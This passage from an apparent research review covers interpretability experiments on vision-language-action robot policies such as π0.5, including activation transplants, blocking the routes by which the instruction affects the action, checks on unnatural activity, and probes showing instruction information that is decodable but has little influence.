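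For π0.5, both readings are partly right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. They used the tests of *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark on which even small shifts sent arms to the memorised place. Five of six policies went almost exclusively to the object's training place, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action:

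- The first route runs through the image. Parts of the network that process the picture read the instruction, and the action expert reads them. Blocking it reduced reaches to the moved object from 29 to 0 (by a stricter count that excludes ambiguous cases).
- The second route runs directly from the instruction to the action expert. Blocking it increased the reaches from 29 to 64.

The image route moves the arm towards the object, and the direct route moves it towards the object's original position. In the original scenes these are the same place, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. When objects were moved, strengthening the image route and removing the direct one raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

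How far the object has moved also matters. When the training place was left empty, π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. This is consistent with the unedited UR10e results, where objects had moved only 10 to 15 cm. A larger displacement might have sent that arm to the old position without any transplant.

### Activity the policy never meets

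A common objection to transplants is that they combine recorded and live activity in ways that never occur naturally, which is a form of the support problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by a separate group led by Satchel Grant (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple geometric example. Suppose natural activity fills a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

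They call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, which can produce the expected behaviour by a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed through the normal mechanism.

Bryce Grant's group measured how far transplanted states in π0.5 were from normal activity, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activity normally varies in each direction. At layer 16, transplanted states were 46.9 from the centre of the activity recorded in other tasks, compared with 18.0 for natural states. When the reference set included the source tasks, the distances were 32.9 and 20.0, so much of the extra distance reflected differences between tasks.

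Their main control is the random vector, which was at least as far from natural activity but didn't make the arm follow the source, so distance alone can't explain why the arm did so with real recordings. It is a weak control for coherent movement, though, because the researchers drew a new direction at every call, and a policy that receives unrelated vectors from one moment to the next will move erratically. The variety of source tasks is more convincing, because any stock movement that unfamiliar activity triggered would not match whichever task had supplied the recording.

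Another reason the objection has little force against the full transplant into π0.5 is that the computation after layer 17 receives only activity from the source run, so it never processes an unnatural combination. This also makes the experiment's outcome nearly inevitable. Edits that leave some live activity in place, such as the half dose or the transplants into SmolVLA, test more of the policy's own computation but are more open to the objection.

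### Information that can be decoded but has little influence

Grant and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activity as input. Probes on the late layers of all five policies that accept language identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But the policies' behaviour often depended much less on the instruction. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with no instruction.

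| Policy | LIBERO-Object, correct | LIBERO-Object, none | LIBERO-Goal, correct | LIBERO-Goal, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | – | – |

All the tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so only the instruction specifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, the scene alone often indicates the task. The influence of the instruction therefore depends on the scene as well as the policy, and a test in LIBERO-Object alone would make OpenVLA-OFT seem to make almost no use of language.

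An edit's influence also depends on the layer. In LIBERO-Goal, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction, computed from runs with the real instruction, at layer 2 of π0.5's vision-language backbone. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction. In an earlier pilot, no edit at layers 9 or 13 had worked, which suggests that the policy uses the instruction in its early layers.

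A less convincing test transplanted only 20 of the 1,024 coordinates in the action expert's last layer. These 20 were enough to identify, with 72% accuracy, which of four tasks the policy was doing. Transplanting them left success at 100% in three of five task pairs and 67% in a fourth. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the goal and the movement are separate. But transplanting 15 coordinates chosen for their link to movement did equally little harm, so the edits may have been too small to matter.

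Other groups have found the same gap between decoding and control. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that after the instruction changes, several policies contain recoverable information about the new target, but the change often fails to redirect the arm. *STAGE* (2026) transplanted activity for a different target into layer 16 of OpenVLA in 100 examples, and the action moved towards the one for the new target in only 37. The paper calls this a preliminary check and warns against treating it as proof that the policy ignores the information. The choice of layer may also matter, since in π0.5 a test of only layers 9 and 13 would have missed the instruction's influence at layer 2.
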